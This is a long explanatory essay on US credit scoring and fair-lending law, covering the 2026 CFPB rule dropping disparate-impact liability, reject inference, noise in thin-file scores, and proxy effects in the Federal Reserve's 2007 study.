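Rona-Tas argues that scoring gave lenders legitimacy partly because it let them escape accountability. The formula protects the bank even when loans go bad, because managers can say they followed standard practice. The loss of choice, which the industry's representative had called a danger in 1974, turned out to benefit lenders.

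Rona-Tas also doubts that people regard scores as fair because they trust computers. People regard them as fair because Congress banned the use of certain characteristics, and Rona-Tas thinks the list reflects which groups had political influence. The American Association of Retired Persons lobbied for older applicants. Renters had no comparable lobby, so a lender can mark applicants down for renting, no matter how reliably they pay.

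Advocates of scoring replied that uniform criteria restrained prejudice. A formula treats the same answers in the same way whoever is on duty, and a lender can check that it leaves out forbidden characteristics. An early enforcement case supports them on this point. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many lenders outside banking, accused the mail-order company Alden's of automatically rejecting waitresses but not waiters, a practice that would have left much less evidence if an officer had followed it quietly. Alden's agreed to stop, without admitting a violation.

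The FTC raised this problem in 1979, when it told the Federal Reserve Board that subtle discrimination might be replacing the blatant kind, and that practices such as discouraging people from applying left no documents for investigators to find. Individual complaints revealed little more. In the first eleven months of 1979 the Board received 38 complaints of unfair refusals or credit terms at the banks it supervised. Its investigators had found a possible violation in only about one of them, and around a third were still open.

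Rona-Tas and the advocates describe the same loss of discretion, and both can be right. An officer who can't depart from the score can't favour white applicants with borderline files, as the Boston officers seem to have done. But the law has to hold someone responsible for what the formula does, and the effects test was the main way to do that when a rule treated everyone alike. Without it, a lender is liable only if someone can prove a discriminatory motive.

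### The 2015 ruling and the 2026 rule

Congress never wrote the effects test into the Act. The test rested on the Board's footnote and on committee reports from 1976, which stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. Agencies repeated this reading for decades. In 1995 and 1997 Congress considered bills that would have required proof of intent, but passed neither.

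The Supreme Court put the reading in doubt in 2015, when *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* allowed disparate-impact claims under a different law, the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, rentals and mortgages. The Court based its decision partly on the Act's wording. The Act forbids people to refuse or "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the justices took those words to refer to consequences. They held that a discrimination law allows such claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives, and if allowing them fits the law's purpose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" race and the other protected characteristics.

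In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over Regulation B from the Board in 2011, proposed removing the effects test. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but the bureau adopted the rule as proposed. It published the rule on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. Under the rule, a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied with intent to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic.

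This matters for scoring because a proxy can get into a formula without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer gives software hundreds of variables and it selects one that tracks race. Under the old test, a regulator could ask whether the lender needed that variable and whether another would do. The new rule requires the regulator to show that someone wanted the result. It still covers the lender in Cegłowski's Senate example, who uses a model to hide a preference, if a plaintiff can prove the motive, but it doesn't cover a model that learned the same preference from old records.

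### The arguments on each side

The fullest legal case for the change is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), which the Justice Department's legal advisers wrote for the FTC in June. They argue that people discriminate "because of" race only if race is a reason for their actions, and that lenders can't have acted on a characteristic they never considered. The Act's exceptions support this reading, because most of them, such as the one for age in scoring systems, allow lenders to consider a protected characteristic openly. The Fair Housing Act, in contrast, has exceptions for neutral criteria such as drug convictions, and these exceptions would be pointless if that law covered only intentional discrimination.

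Opponents have a good reply to the argument from wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court also allowed effects claims under the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, which lacks the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" and is worded much like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the Court borrowed the meaning from the neighbouring section on sales and rentals, which has the phrase. That reading is plausible, but the Court did not explicitly say so. The Office also quotes a legal scholar, Winnie Taylor, as conceding in 2018 that the 2015 ruling's textual analysis doesn't support effects claims under the credit law.

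The two sides also disagree about history. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, stresses that Congress knew about the Board's reading for decades and left it alone. The Office replies that Congress's inaction counts as approval only if the interpretation was settled, and no federal appeals court had squarely decided the question. It adds that the 1976 committee reports were commenting on a ban Congress had written two years earlier.

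In 2018 the same Office had told the Bureau that the effects test was a reasonable interpretation. Courts then deferred to reasonable agency interpretations of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended this deference in 2024, and the Office then looked for what it considers the single best meaning. The change also weakens the new rule's authority, since judges no longer have to defer to the Bureau.

The policy dispute is mostly about what lenders do when they fear a lawsuit. The Bureau argued that the effects test encourages them to balance their approvals by race, which may be unconstitutional, and that it could deter policies that widen access to credit. The National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the Bureau gave no examples of such balancing from fifty years of experience with the test. It says the test changed how lenders treat non-taxable income and criminal records. A trade group whose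 members include the online lender Upstart told the Bureau that the test supported innovation.

Some industry commenters also worried that lenders who look for unequal effects and correct them could now be accused of intentional discrimination, because they would be changing a policy with race in mind. If that fear spreads, lenders may stop measuring the gaps in their own models. The two fair-lending consultancies among the plaintiffs say lenders have already cut back on using their services, though the firms have an obvious interest in the outcome.

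### The lawsuits and the FTC's withdrawal

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They argue that the Bureau misread the Act and failed to justify its change of position, and that its acting director had no lawful authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site, reported that written arguments are scheduled from late September into December.

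The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October together with an association of community developers, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force.

In August 2026 both remaining FTC commissioners voted to adopt the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, under which the agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. It will continue to bring cases over intentional discrimination. The commissioners argued that almost any policy affects groups differently, so the disparate-impact test gives officials too much freedom to choose whom to pursue. They also criticised the common method of guessing borrowers'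 race from their surnames and addresses. The method does make errors, but investigators use it largely because lenders don't record race, the same gap Cherry faced in 1980. The FTC also announced that it had agreed to loosen some compliance obligations from past settlements with car dealers.

The effects test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own versions, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* warns lenders. Applicants can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask a judge to reject the Bureau's reading. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, and this may cover what they do while the rule stands, even if a court later strikes it down. For credit cards, car loans and other consumer credit, the federal agencies now look only for intentional discrimination, which is the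 hardest kind to find when a formula makes the decision.

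## What a score predicts and whose records it learns from

Before assigning points, developers choose what a credit score should predict and which past borrowers' records to build it from. These choices affect who gets a loan, but developers make them without mentioning race, sex or age, so a regulator who looks only for discriminatory intent will seldom have reason to question either choice.

### Predicting missed payments

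Most lenders score applicants by their likelihood of missing payments rather than by likely profit. VantageScore 4.0, a widely used general-purpose score, estimates the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years, according to *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026). The FICO score predicts the same outcome.

People who pay on time are not always profitable for the bank. Rona-Tas notes that about two in five American cardholders pay off their balance every month and so borrow for free, while the bank earns interest and late fees from people who carry large balances and sometimes miss a payment. Even a borrower who defaults near the end of a loan can be profitable, because the bank has already collected most of the interest.

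Rona-Tas gives three reasons why banks predict missed payments rather than profit. Most bankers and most of the public think it is wrong to break a promise to pay, so a bank that refused people for paying too promptly would face outrage. Most banks also can't work out the profit on each account. And a high default rate damages a bank's reputation even when the loans make money.

This target protects some borrowers, since a score built to predict profit might favour people who run up fees. But it can also lead a lender to reject profitable customers, like the immigrants whom the British lender's examiners turned away. The target doesn't measure hardship either, so a loan counts as good whether the borrower skips meals to make every payment or pays easily.

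Scoring also depends on a target that people can agree on. Rona-Tas quotes a former credit-bureau salesperson who recalled that an attempt to use the same methods to pick university students failed because nobody could define performance. Lenders had an obvious target in missed payments, which are easy to record and look like plain facts about the borrower.

### When the loan makes the borrower risky

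A missed payment can also result from the loan's terms. A $10,000 loan over five years costs about $193 a month at 6 percent interest and $254 at 18 percent. Someone who can spare $220 a month will repay the first loan and fall behind on the second. The missed payments then lower the score that the next lender sees, as if the borrower were unreliable. If the first lender charged 18 percent because of the borrower's race, the score now counts the effect of that discrimination as credit risk. Later lenders can refuse the borrower in good faith. This would be bias laundering in the sense defined earlier, even though nobody set out to disguise the bias.

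Rice and Swesnik, then working for the National Fair Housing Alliance, argued in *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring on Communities of Color* (2013) that this happened on a large scale. They describe a dual credit market, in which white borrowers could get cheap, regulated loans and other borrowers had to use costlier lenders. From the 1930s, federal agencies rated Black neighbourhoods as high-risk, which kept their residents from getting government-backed mortgages that required a 10 percent down payment rather than the usual 33 percent.

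By the 2000s lenders were seeking out the same neighbourhoods to sell subprime mortgages, which have higher rates and harsher terms. In 2005 and 2006 roughly 54 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of Latino borrowers received subprime loans, compared with about 17 percent of white borrowers. Weaker finances account for some of the difference, but Rice and Swesnik cite an analysis in which 41 percent of the subprime loans made in 2004 went to people who would have qualified for an ordinary loan. Countrywide, once the country's largest lender, paid $335 million to settle federal claims that it steered qualified Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages.

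Rice and Swesnik compare the resulting scores to a driving test in a car with bad brakes. The examiner accurately records how many cones the driver knocks over, but the count doesn't measure the driver's skill.

Their best evidence is a 2010 study by Ding and colleagues, which matched subprime borrowers with similar people who had received low-cost, fixed-rate loans through a programme for low- and moderate-income buyers. The subprime borrowers' default rate was four to five times higher. Adjustable rates and prepayment penalties were associated with more defaults even after the researchers controlled for credit scores. Matching only accounts for characteristics that researchers can observe, and the subprime borrowers may have had less savings or less patience for paperwork. But such differences alone seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

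The newest evidence points the other way for most of the gap in scores. Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on something in the previous four years, compared with 36 percent of white people. Most often they had fallen behind on bills rather than loans. Among Black 30-year-olds, more than 36 percent had overdue bills with collection agencies for services such as phone, television, gas and electricity. Another 24 percent had overdue medical bills, which VantageScore 4.0 no longer counts. By comparison, 15 percent had fallen behind on credit cards, 10 percent on car loans and about zero on mortgages.

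Phone and power companies mostly offer everyone standard terms, so Bakker and colleagues conclude that unequal terms are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The Federal Reserve Board's 2007 report had also found that loan terms explained little of the repayment gap between groups with the same scores.

The two sides are mostly describing different people. Subprime steering hurt home buyers in the mid-2000s, and there is good reason to think it damaged the records of many who would have repaid a cheaper loan. But the average gap between Black and white scores is already 95 points at age 25, before most people have a mortgage. Overcharging could still matter indirectly, because someone who pays too much for a car may then miss a phone bill. However, income and wealth together explain at most about a third of the repayment gaps in Bakker and colleagues' data, so it would be surprising if loan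 prices explained much more.

### Guessing about the people a lender refused

A lender sees repayment only from people it approved, so a scorecard learns how likely someone is to repay given that a bank lent to them, as Rona-Tas puts it, but the lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay.

This matters less if the lender based its past decisions entirely on facts in its records. A refused renter with two years in a job will then behave much like an approved one, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that some standard models need no correction in that case. The problem is more serious when something outside the data affected the decision. Their example is an officer who overrides a passing score because of a court judgment that the scorecard doesn't include. Prejudice has the same effect on the data. If officers turned away immigrants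 with good files, the records contain too few immigrants, and nothing in them shows why.

Developers try to make up for the missing outcomes with reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the data. In the crudest method, they score these applicants with the existing scorecard and label everyone below some threshold a defaulter. In another, called parcelling, they sort the applicants into bands by score and assume a default rate for each band. The analyst usually sets that rate higher than the one for approved borrowers in the same band, and has to decide how much higher.

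Suppose a lender approves 100 of 200 applicants, and 5 of them default. Of the 100 it refuses, 10 would have defaulted, so the true default rate is 15 out of 200, or 7.5 percent. If the analyst assumes that 30 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender records a rate of 35 out of 200, or 17.5 percent.

Lenders use scores to rank people, so an overestimate that applied equally to everyone would do limited harm. But refusals are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 80 of the 200 applicants rent, 120 own their homes, and the lender refused most of the renters.

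| Group | Approved | Of these, defaulted | Refused | Would have defaulted | Analyst assumes | True risk | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20 | 1 | 60 | 6 | 18 | 8.75 percent | 23.75 percent |
| Homeowners | 80 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 12 | 6.7 percent | 13.3 percent |

Approved renters and approved homeowners both defaulted at a rate of 5 percent. The true difference in risk between all renters and all homeowners is about 2 percentage points, but in the completed data it is more than 10. The analyst assumed that 30 percent of the refused people in each group would default. Because the lender had refused renters more often, this assumption makes renters look much riskier than they are. The new scorecard will take points off for renting, so the lender will approve fewer renters and have even fewer chances to learn that it was wrong.

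If the same thing happened to immigrants instead of renters, the score would treat an officer's prejudice as a statistical pattern. The mistake would be hard to catch. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), when refusals depended on something outside the data, reject inference (estimating how refused applicants would have repaid) relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test the resulting model.

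A few researchers have checked the guesses against real outcomes. In *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik describes experiments on a rare sample from a lender that had accepted almost everyone. The sample showed which people the lender would normally have refused and how they repaid. Even knowing exactly how those people repaid improved predictions only modestly. One statistical correction achieved a little of that improvement, and another common method, which gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the refused ones, made predictions worse.

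Kozodoi and colleagues had data from an online lender that had approved some applicants at random. Their new reject-inference method beat older ones, but they still concluded that reject inference has modest potential. Correcting how scorecards are tested was more useful. A test on approved borrowers alone makes a scorecard look more accurate than it is, because the riskiest applicants are missing. They estimated that correcting for this when choosing how many people to approve could raise profit by about 8 percent.

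These results are about overall accuracy and profit, though. A lender that misjudged 60 renters could lose very little money, even if those 60 were most of the renters who applied.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Scores can also be wrong because an applicant's file contains little information. Someone with one credit card opened last year has what lenders call a thin file. Immigrants usually start with an empty one, even if they borrowed and repaid loans abroad. A score based on so little information contains more random error, or noise, which leads lenders to refuse good borrowers even when every weight in the formula is fair.

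To see how, imagine a scale of reliability on which the average applicant is at 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The lender wants to approve people at 60 or above, but it sees only a score, which equals true reliability plus a random error. A sensible lender therefore doesn't take the score at face value. It mixes the score with the average:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average, where w = V / (V + E)

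Here V, the variance of true reliability, is 100, and E is the variance of the error. Let E be 25 for people with thick files, so that w is 0.8, and 150 for people with thin files, so that w is 0.4. Two applicants, the first with a thick file and the second with a thin one, both have a true reliability of 70 and both score 70. The lender estimates the first applicant's reliability at 66 and approves the loan. It estimates the second applicant's at 58 and refuses.

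A lender that ignored all this and used 60 as the cutoff would do no better. Someone whose true reliability is 70 would score below 60 about 2 percent of the time with a thick file and about 21 percent of the time with a thin one. Some unreliable people with thin files would also be approved by luck, so noise hurts the lender as well.

### How much noise costs

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the American mortgage market. They linked the anonymised credit reports of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to property records, lender data and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and checked the results against what mortgage borrowers had reported. They counted the poorest quarter of applicants as low-income.

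Refused applicants have no mortgage repayment records, so the researchers looked at their other debts. They counted an applicant as refused if a mortgage lender checked the person's credit and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, though some of these applicants had probably just changed their minds. More than 90 percent of applicants had some other loan or card, so the researchers could see whether a refused applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. Among approved applicants, falling behind on these debts was closely associated with defaulting on the mortgage itself.

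They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0 separated people who fell behind from people who didn't. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who didn't fall behind above a randomly chosen person who did. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the score ranks every such pair correctly. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

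### A fairer formula or better data

This gap in accuracy has two obvious possible explanations. The formula may fit the majority best, because most of the people whose records were used to build it belong to the majority and the law forbids developers to build a separate formula for each race. Minority borrowers' files may also hold less information.

Blattner and Nelson first tested whether the formula caused the gap in accuracy between groups. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report, and these were about as accurate as the commercial score. They then trained separate models for each group, and in another test gave both groups equal weight. Neither change made any real difference to the gap, whether they used simple statistical models or machine learning. The same facts predicted default in much the same way for both groups.

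The files mattered much more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have done so. Differences like these explained 46 to 53 percent of the gap in accuracy.

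The rest of the gap was mostly among people with clean records, whose first default is harder to predict. Adding payday-loan records, which ordinary credit reports usually omit, did not narrow the gap. The researchers suspect that less stable incomes make some people's defaults harder to predict from any credit file. If so, better reporting could never remove the whole gap.

To estimate how a score's accuracy affects lending, the researchers needed a model of how lenders decide, which required knowing how risky the borrowers at the edge of approval were. American regulators examine banks at fixed intervals under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages lending in poorer areas. Banks lend more freely there just before an exam, and the extra borrowers are the marginal ones. If ten extra loans bring three extra defaults, the marginal default rate is 30 percent. The rates they found were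 6.9 percent for marginal minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others, so lenders did not seem to be holding minority applicants to a higher standard.

In Blattner and Nelson's model, the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores, measured by its standard deviation. When they reduced the error to the other group's level and left everything else unchanged, including the real differences in risk, approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders no longer refusing people they should have approved.

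For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because more accurate scores also showed that lenders had been approving some borrowers by mistake. The low-income estimate is also less certain because the bank exams had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

In another of their experiments, the gap in mistaken refusals widened when the model's lender had only the credit score, which weakens the case for relying on the score alone. The other information that lenders use, such as the applicant's debts relative to income and the size of the down payment, was making up for some of the noise in the score.

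The 8-point result depends on assumptions about competition and the shape of the risk distribution. It also assumes that better information becomes available without specifying its source, so it is best read as an estimate of the loss caused by the noise.

### Adding data

Better information could come from bills that people already pay. Rice and Swesnik want lenders to use a wider range of financial data, partly because credit reports record missed payments more readily than payments made on time. A payday lender usually doesn't report a loan that the customer repays on time, but an unpaid loan may go to a debt collector and then appear on the credit report. Some credit bureaus would not accept reports from lenders with fewer than 500 or 1,000 customer files, which shut out many community lenders. In Bakker and colleagues' data, a little over a third of Black 30-year-olds had overdue household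 bills on file. Most did not, and a full record of their payments, which credit reports may lack, could count in their favour.

Added data may also help less than Blattner and Nelson's estimate suggests. Bakker and colleagues found that 94 percent of Black Americans had a credit file by age 30, and that they averaged 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white Americans. This is consistent with the finding on thin files, since one group can have more people with only one or two accounts even when the averages are similar, and mortgage applicants are a select group. But late payments explained 65 percent of the early gap between Black and white scores, while the age and type of people's first account explained only about 1 percent.

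More data could even widen the gap. Bakker and colleagues cite research on mortgage applications by Fuster and colleagues, in which adding more account information increased the difference between Black and white applicants' scores. Bakker and colleagues' own results suggest why. Among people born between 1978 and 1985 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black people fell 90 days behind in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white people. A score that captured this difference would average about 130 points lower for Black people than for white people, instead of about 100.

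Blattner and Nelson's simulations showed that noise can produce that pattern without any bias in the formula. If members of one group repay less reliably on average, more of those who score 650 got there through an error in their favor. So the same noise that makes lenders refuse good borrowers can make a group's scores look too generous on average. Removing the noise would help reliable people whose scores are too low and hurt others whose scores are too high. Blattner and Nelson's experiment reduced the noise only for disadvantaged applicants, but a new source of data would reduce it for everyone.

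Data on rent payments and cash flow (money moving in and out of a bank account) would test this directly. Cash-flow data would show a lender much of what Bakker and colleagues could see in tax records, where income alone explained at most 19 percent of the repayment gap between Black and white people. This gives reason to doubt that such data would eliminate the average gap, but a lender could still use them to find reliable applicants who have too little credit history to show it.

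People with the least data are the least likely to get the loan that would produce more data. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, meaning that past refusals keep affecting scores long after the original reason for them has gone. Scores change slowly. When Bakker and colleagues divided people in their twenties into five groups by their scores in 2008, the second-lowest group was 134 points behind the second-highest. Twelve years later, the gap was still 122 points.

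## Inputs that stand in for race, sex and age

A lender can easily leave race and sex off its scorecard, and an examiner can easily confirm it, but race and sex can still affect the score through permitted inputs. Statisticians call an input a proxy if it predicts repayment partly because it indicates which group an applicant belongs to. Home ownership, which earns 20 extra points on the invented card, might be a proxy.

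### How renting can stand in for a group

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Ten percent of group A defaulted, compared with 5 percent of group B, for reasons the lender cannot see, such as whether borrowers had relatives who could help in a bad month. Within each group, renters and owners defaulted at the same rate. But 80 people in group A rented, and only 20 in group B did.

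The lender doesn't record group membership, so it pools everyone. Of its 100 renters, 9 defaulted, 8 from group A and 1 from group B. Of its 100 owners, 6 defaulted, 2 from group A and 4 from group B. An analyst who saw default rates of 9 percent for renters and 6 percent for owners would take points off for renting. That would meet the industry's standards, because renting does predict default in these records and would keep predicting it each time the lender revalidated the scorecard.

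The prediction is badly wrong about individuals, though. A renter from group B has a 5 percent risk of default, but the lender estimates 9 percent. An owner from group A has a 10 percent risk, but the lender estimates 6 percent. The lender would therefore prefer to lend to the owner, who is the riskier borrower.

A developer who knew everyone's group could expose the problem by including group membership when fitting the model. Without it, the fitted formula for risk, in percent, is

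risk = 6 + 3 × (1 if the applicant rents)

With group membership included, the formula becomes

risk = 5 + 0 × (1 if the applicant rents) + 5 × (1 if the applicant is in group A)

The weight on renting has dropped from 3 to 0, so renting had weight only because it stood in for the group. When scoring new applicants, the developer ignores their group and gives everyone the average value of the last term, which is 2.5. Everyone then has a predicted risk of 7.5 percent, and nobody loses points for renting.

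Most real inputs would keep some of their weight. Suppose renters in each group default 1 percentage point more often than owners in the same group. The pooled records now show 10 percent for renters and 6 percent for owners, a gap of 4 points, which splits into a real part and a proxy part:

weight without group = real effect + risk gap between groups × (group A's share of renters − group A's share of owners)

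4 = 1 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2)

The proxy part is 3 points. It would disappear if the two groups defaulted equally often or were equally likely to rent. An input can therefore act as a proxy for race only if race is associated with both repayment and the input.

The developer could get the same answer by fitting the model on group B's records alone, since everyone in them belongs to the same group. Both methods require knowing each person's group, and lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't have that information.

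### The Federal Reserve's test

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether credit scoring harmed the groups that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects. The resulting study, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), was the first to combine demographic records with credit files for a large national sample. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, supplied the anonymous files of 301,536 people as of June 2003 and updated them in December 2004. The Social Security Administration supplied race, sex, and date and place of birth from people's applications for Social Security cards. Applicants could leave race blank, and until 1981 the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", so the staff had to estimate some of the missing details.

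Commercial formulas were secret, so the staff built their own score by following industry practice. They started with 312 characteristics that TransUnion calculates from credit files, such as the number of late accounts. Software picked the characteristic that best predicted serious delinquency over the next 18 months, then kept adding whichever one improved the prediction most. It stopped when another would have improved the separation of good and bad borrowers by less than 0.75 percent. The staff used the 19 chosen characteristics across three scorecards, for people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with serious past defaults. The finished model predicted about as well as commercial scores.

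The scores here are ranks in the population on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 in the middle. On a TransUnion score, the mean rank was 54.0 for white people, 54.8 for Asian people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. More than half of Black people were in the bottom fifth of scores, compared with 16 percent of white people. Men and women differed by less than 2 points. The gap between the youngest and oldest people was larger than the gap between Black and white people, with a mean of 34.3 for those under 30 and 68.1 for those aged 62 or over.

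Part of the racial gap reflects other differences between the groups. The staff predicted what Black people's scores would be if they scored like white people of the same age, sex and marital status, which reduced the gap between Black and white people from 28.3 points to 22.8. Adding estimates of income reduced it to 18.7, and adding the average score of the person's neighbourhood reduced it to 13.4, so these factors together account for about 53 percent of the gap. The same factors account for about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people, reducing it from 15.7 points to 3.9.

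These shares probably overstate how much was explained. A neighbourhood's average score is made of the same kind of scores the staff were trying to explain. If lenders had overcharged the residents of a Black neighbourhood for years, its average score would be lower, and this method would count the damage as explained. The income figures were also rough, since the staff had only the census average for people of the same race and age in the same neighbourhood.

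The study also showed that guessing race from addresses can hide much of the gap between Black and white scores. When the staff used the racial make-up of each person's census block instead of Social Security records, the gap shrank from 28.4 points to 15.1, and the unexplained part shrank from 13.4 points to 2.5. Fair Isaac had earlier defended its scores with a study of roughly 800,000 files that compared ZIP codes with large minority populations to the rest. That study found that the same characteristics predicted repayment in both groups, and the Federal Reserve's results support this, but comparing neighbourhoods is a weak way to measure gaps between people.

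### What happened when the staff added race

Black borrowers repaid less often than their scores predicted. Over the 18 months, 65.9 percent of them fell seriously behind on an account or acquired a new debt-collection or similar public record, compared with a predicted 60.3 percent. For newly opened accounts, the actual rate was 21.7 percent and the predicted rate was 18.3 percent. Asian people, married people and recent immigrants repaid better than predicted. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood reduced the 5.6-point difference for Black borrowers only to 4.7 points.

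The renting example suggests that a formula that ignores groups will underpredict in this way. In the example, the lender's average prediction is 8.4 percent for group A, where 10 percent default, and 6.6 percent for group B, where 5 percent default. If renting had been a perfect stand-in for group, with everyone in group A renting and nobody in group B, the predictions would have matched the true rates. So the underprediction for Black borrowers suggests that credit files were at best a weak stand-in for race.

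The staff tested this by refitting their 19-characteristic model without letting race influence the weights. One version used only white people's records. Another used everyone's and included race in the fitting but not in the scoring. Black people's mean score rose by 0.1 point in both. Only about 2 percent of all people moved by 5 points or more, and the model predicted as well as before. Critics had singled out accounts with finance companies, which Black and Hispanic borrowers use more than white borrowers do, but the weight on those accounts hardly changed. Doing the same for sex also changed almost nothing.

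Age gave a different result. When the staff removed its influence from the weights, the mean score of people aged 62 or over rose by 1.5 points, while that of people under 30 fell by 0.4 and that of recent immigrants by 0.7. The cause was mainly the average age of a person's accounts. Older people repay well, but the original model undervalued long credit histories, probably because people over 62 repaid slightly worse than their files suggested and people in their middle and late twenties slightly better.

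Deleting the characteristic would therefore have made the scores less accurate. On the scorecard for clean records, it would have raised the scores of people under 30 by 5.4 points and those of recent immigrants by 6.7. But judged by later repayment, the scores of 46 percent of people would have moved in the wrong direction and only 30 percent in the right one. Recent immigrants did have lower scores than their repayment justified, because their short American credit files resembled those of 25-year-olds while they repaid their debts like people their own age. The Federal Reserve suggested using more data, such as rent payments and credit records from abroad.

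The Federal Reserve found that most of the 312 characteristics had only a minimal correlation with race and that none had a high one, which is good evidence that credit-bureau scores in 2003 did not work by inferring race. But refitting the model to test for this detects only inputs that take some of their weight from group membership. An overdue bill that predicts default among white people keeps its weight in every version of the model. If Black people have more overdue bills because they have less wealth, or because earlier lenders treated them worse, the refitted model lowers their scores just as much. The average gap of 28 points between Black and white people therefore remained almost unchanged in the test.

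### Bradford's objections

Calvin Bradford, a fair-housing consultant who had worked at the University of Minnesota, was an early critic of the study. In *Credit scores not biased, but data types could be broadened*, a syndicated column in the Daily Herald, Bradford objected that the data were old, the sample was too small, and Black and Hispanic homeowners with mortgages were underrepresented. The researchers summarised their work in an academic journal article, *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit* (Brevoort, Avery and Canner, 2009), and the journal published a critical commentary by Bradford in response.

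The complaint that the data are old is weak, since the Federal Reserve's staff needed files old enough to show what happened next. The complaint that the sample is small is partly right. Three hundred thousand files are plenty for comparing group averages but few for building a score, and VantageScore's developers used about 15 million. The Federal Reserve admitted that its sample allowed only three scorecards and left no separate group of people for testing the model.

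Underrepresentation could have made the proxy effect look smaller than it was. If the lender in the renting example had 100 borrowers from group B but only 10 from group A, with the same habits as before, renters would default at about 6.4 percent and owners at about 5.1. The penalty for renting would fall from 3 percentage points to 1.3, because group A would have less influence on the default rates. Black people are a minority of borrowers, so their repayment has limited influence on the weights even in a perfectly representative national sample.

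Bradford's strongest point was that Black borrowers who are overcharged for a mortgage have higher monthly debts and are more likely to miss payments. Federal Reserve figures showed that Black borrowers paid 0.39 percentage points more for mortgages than white borrowers with the same scores, and 0.26 points more after adjustments for the loan, the lender, the neighbourhood and personal characteristics. Overcharging could already have lowered Black borrowers' scores, so Bradford could still be right even though the Federal Reserve's staff found that loan terms explained little of the repayment gap at equal scores. Paul Hancock, who once ran the Justice Department's fair-lending unit, told the same column that the score gaps were "startling". He blamed segregation, unequal schooling and other inequities, and concluded that lenders could not carry the whole burden.

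The staff tested only information in credit-bureau files, so their result doesn't cover the ZIP codes that Amoco scored, the home ownership on the invented card, or the education data that some online lenders later used.

### The same question in car insurance

Car insurers also use credit files to set prices, and Congress gave the FTC that half of the study it ordered in 2003. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (FTC, 2007) tested whether the scores worked only by standing in for race, ethnicity or income, and found that they did not. Among Black drivers, as among others, people with higher scores made fewer claims. But the scores did act to a small extent as a proxy for race and ethnicity, which raised predicted risk by roughly 1.1 percent for Black drivers and 0.7 percent for Hispanic drivers. The agency also concluded that differences in scores probably affected what each group paid.

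Both sides said the result supported them. The Consumer Federation of America (2007), together with civil rights groups, read it as proof that the scores were a proxy for race, and complained that the industry had chosen the data. insideARM, a trade news site, reported that the data came from five insurers with 27 percent of the market and that one of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the data. A few weeks later, according to PropertyCasualty360, the insurers' trade groups cited the Federal Reserve's report as confirmation, although the Federal Reserve had not studied insurance.

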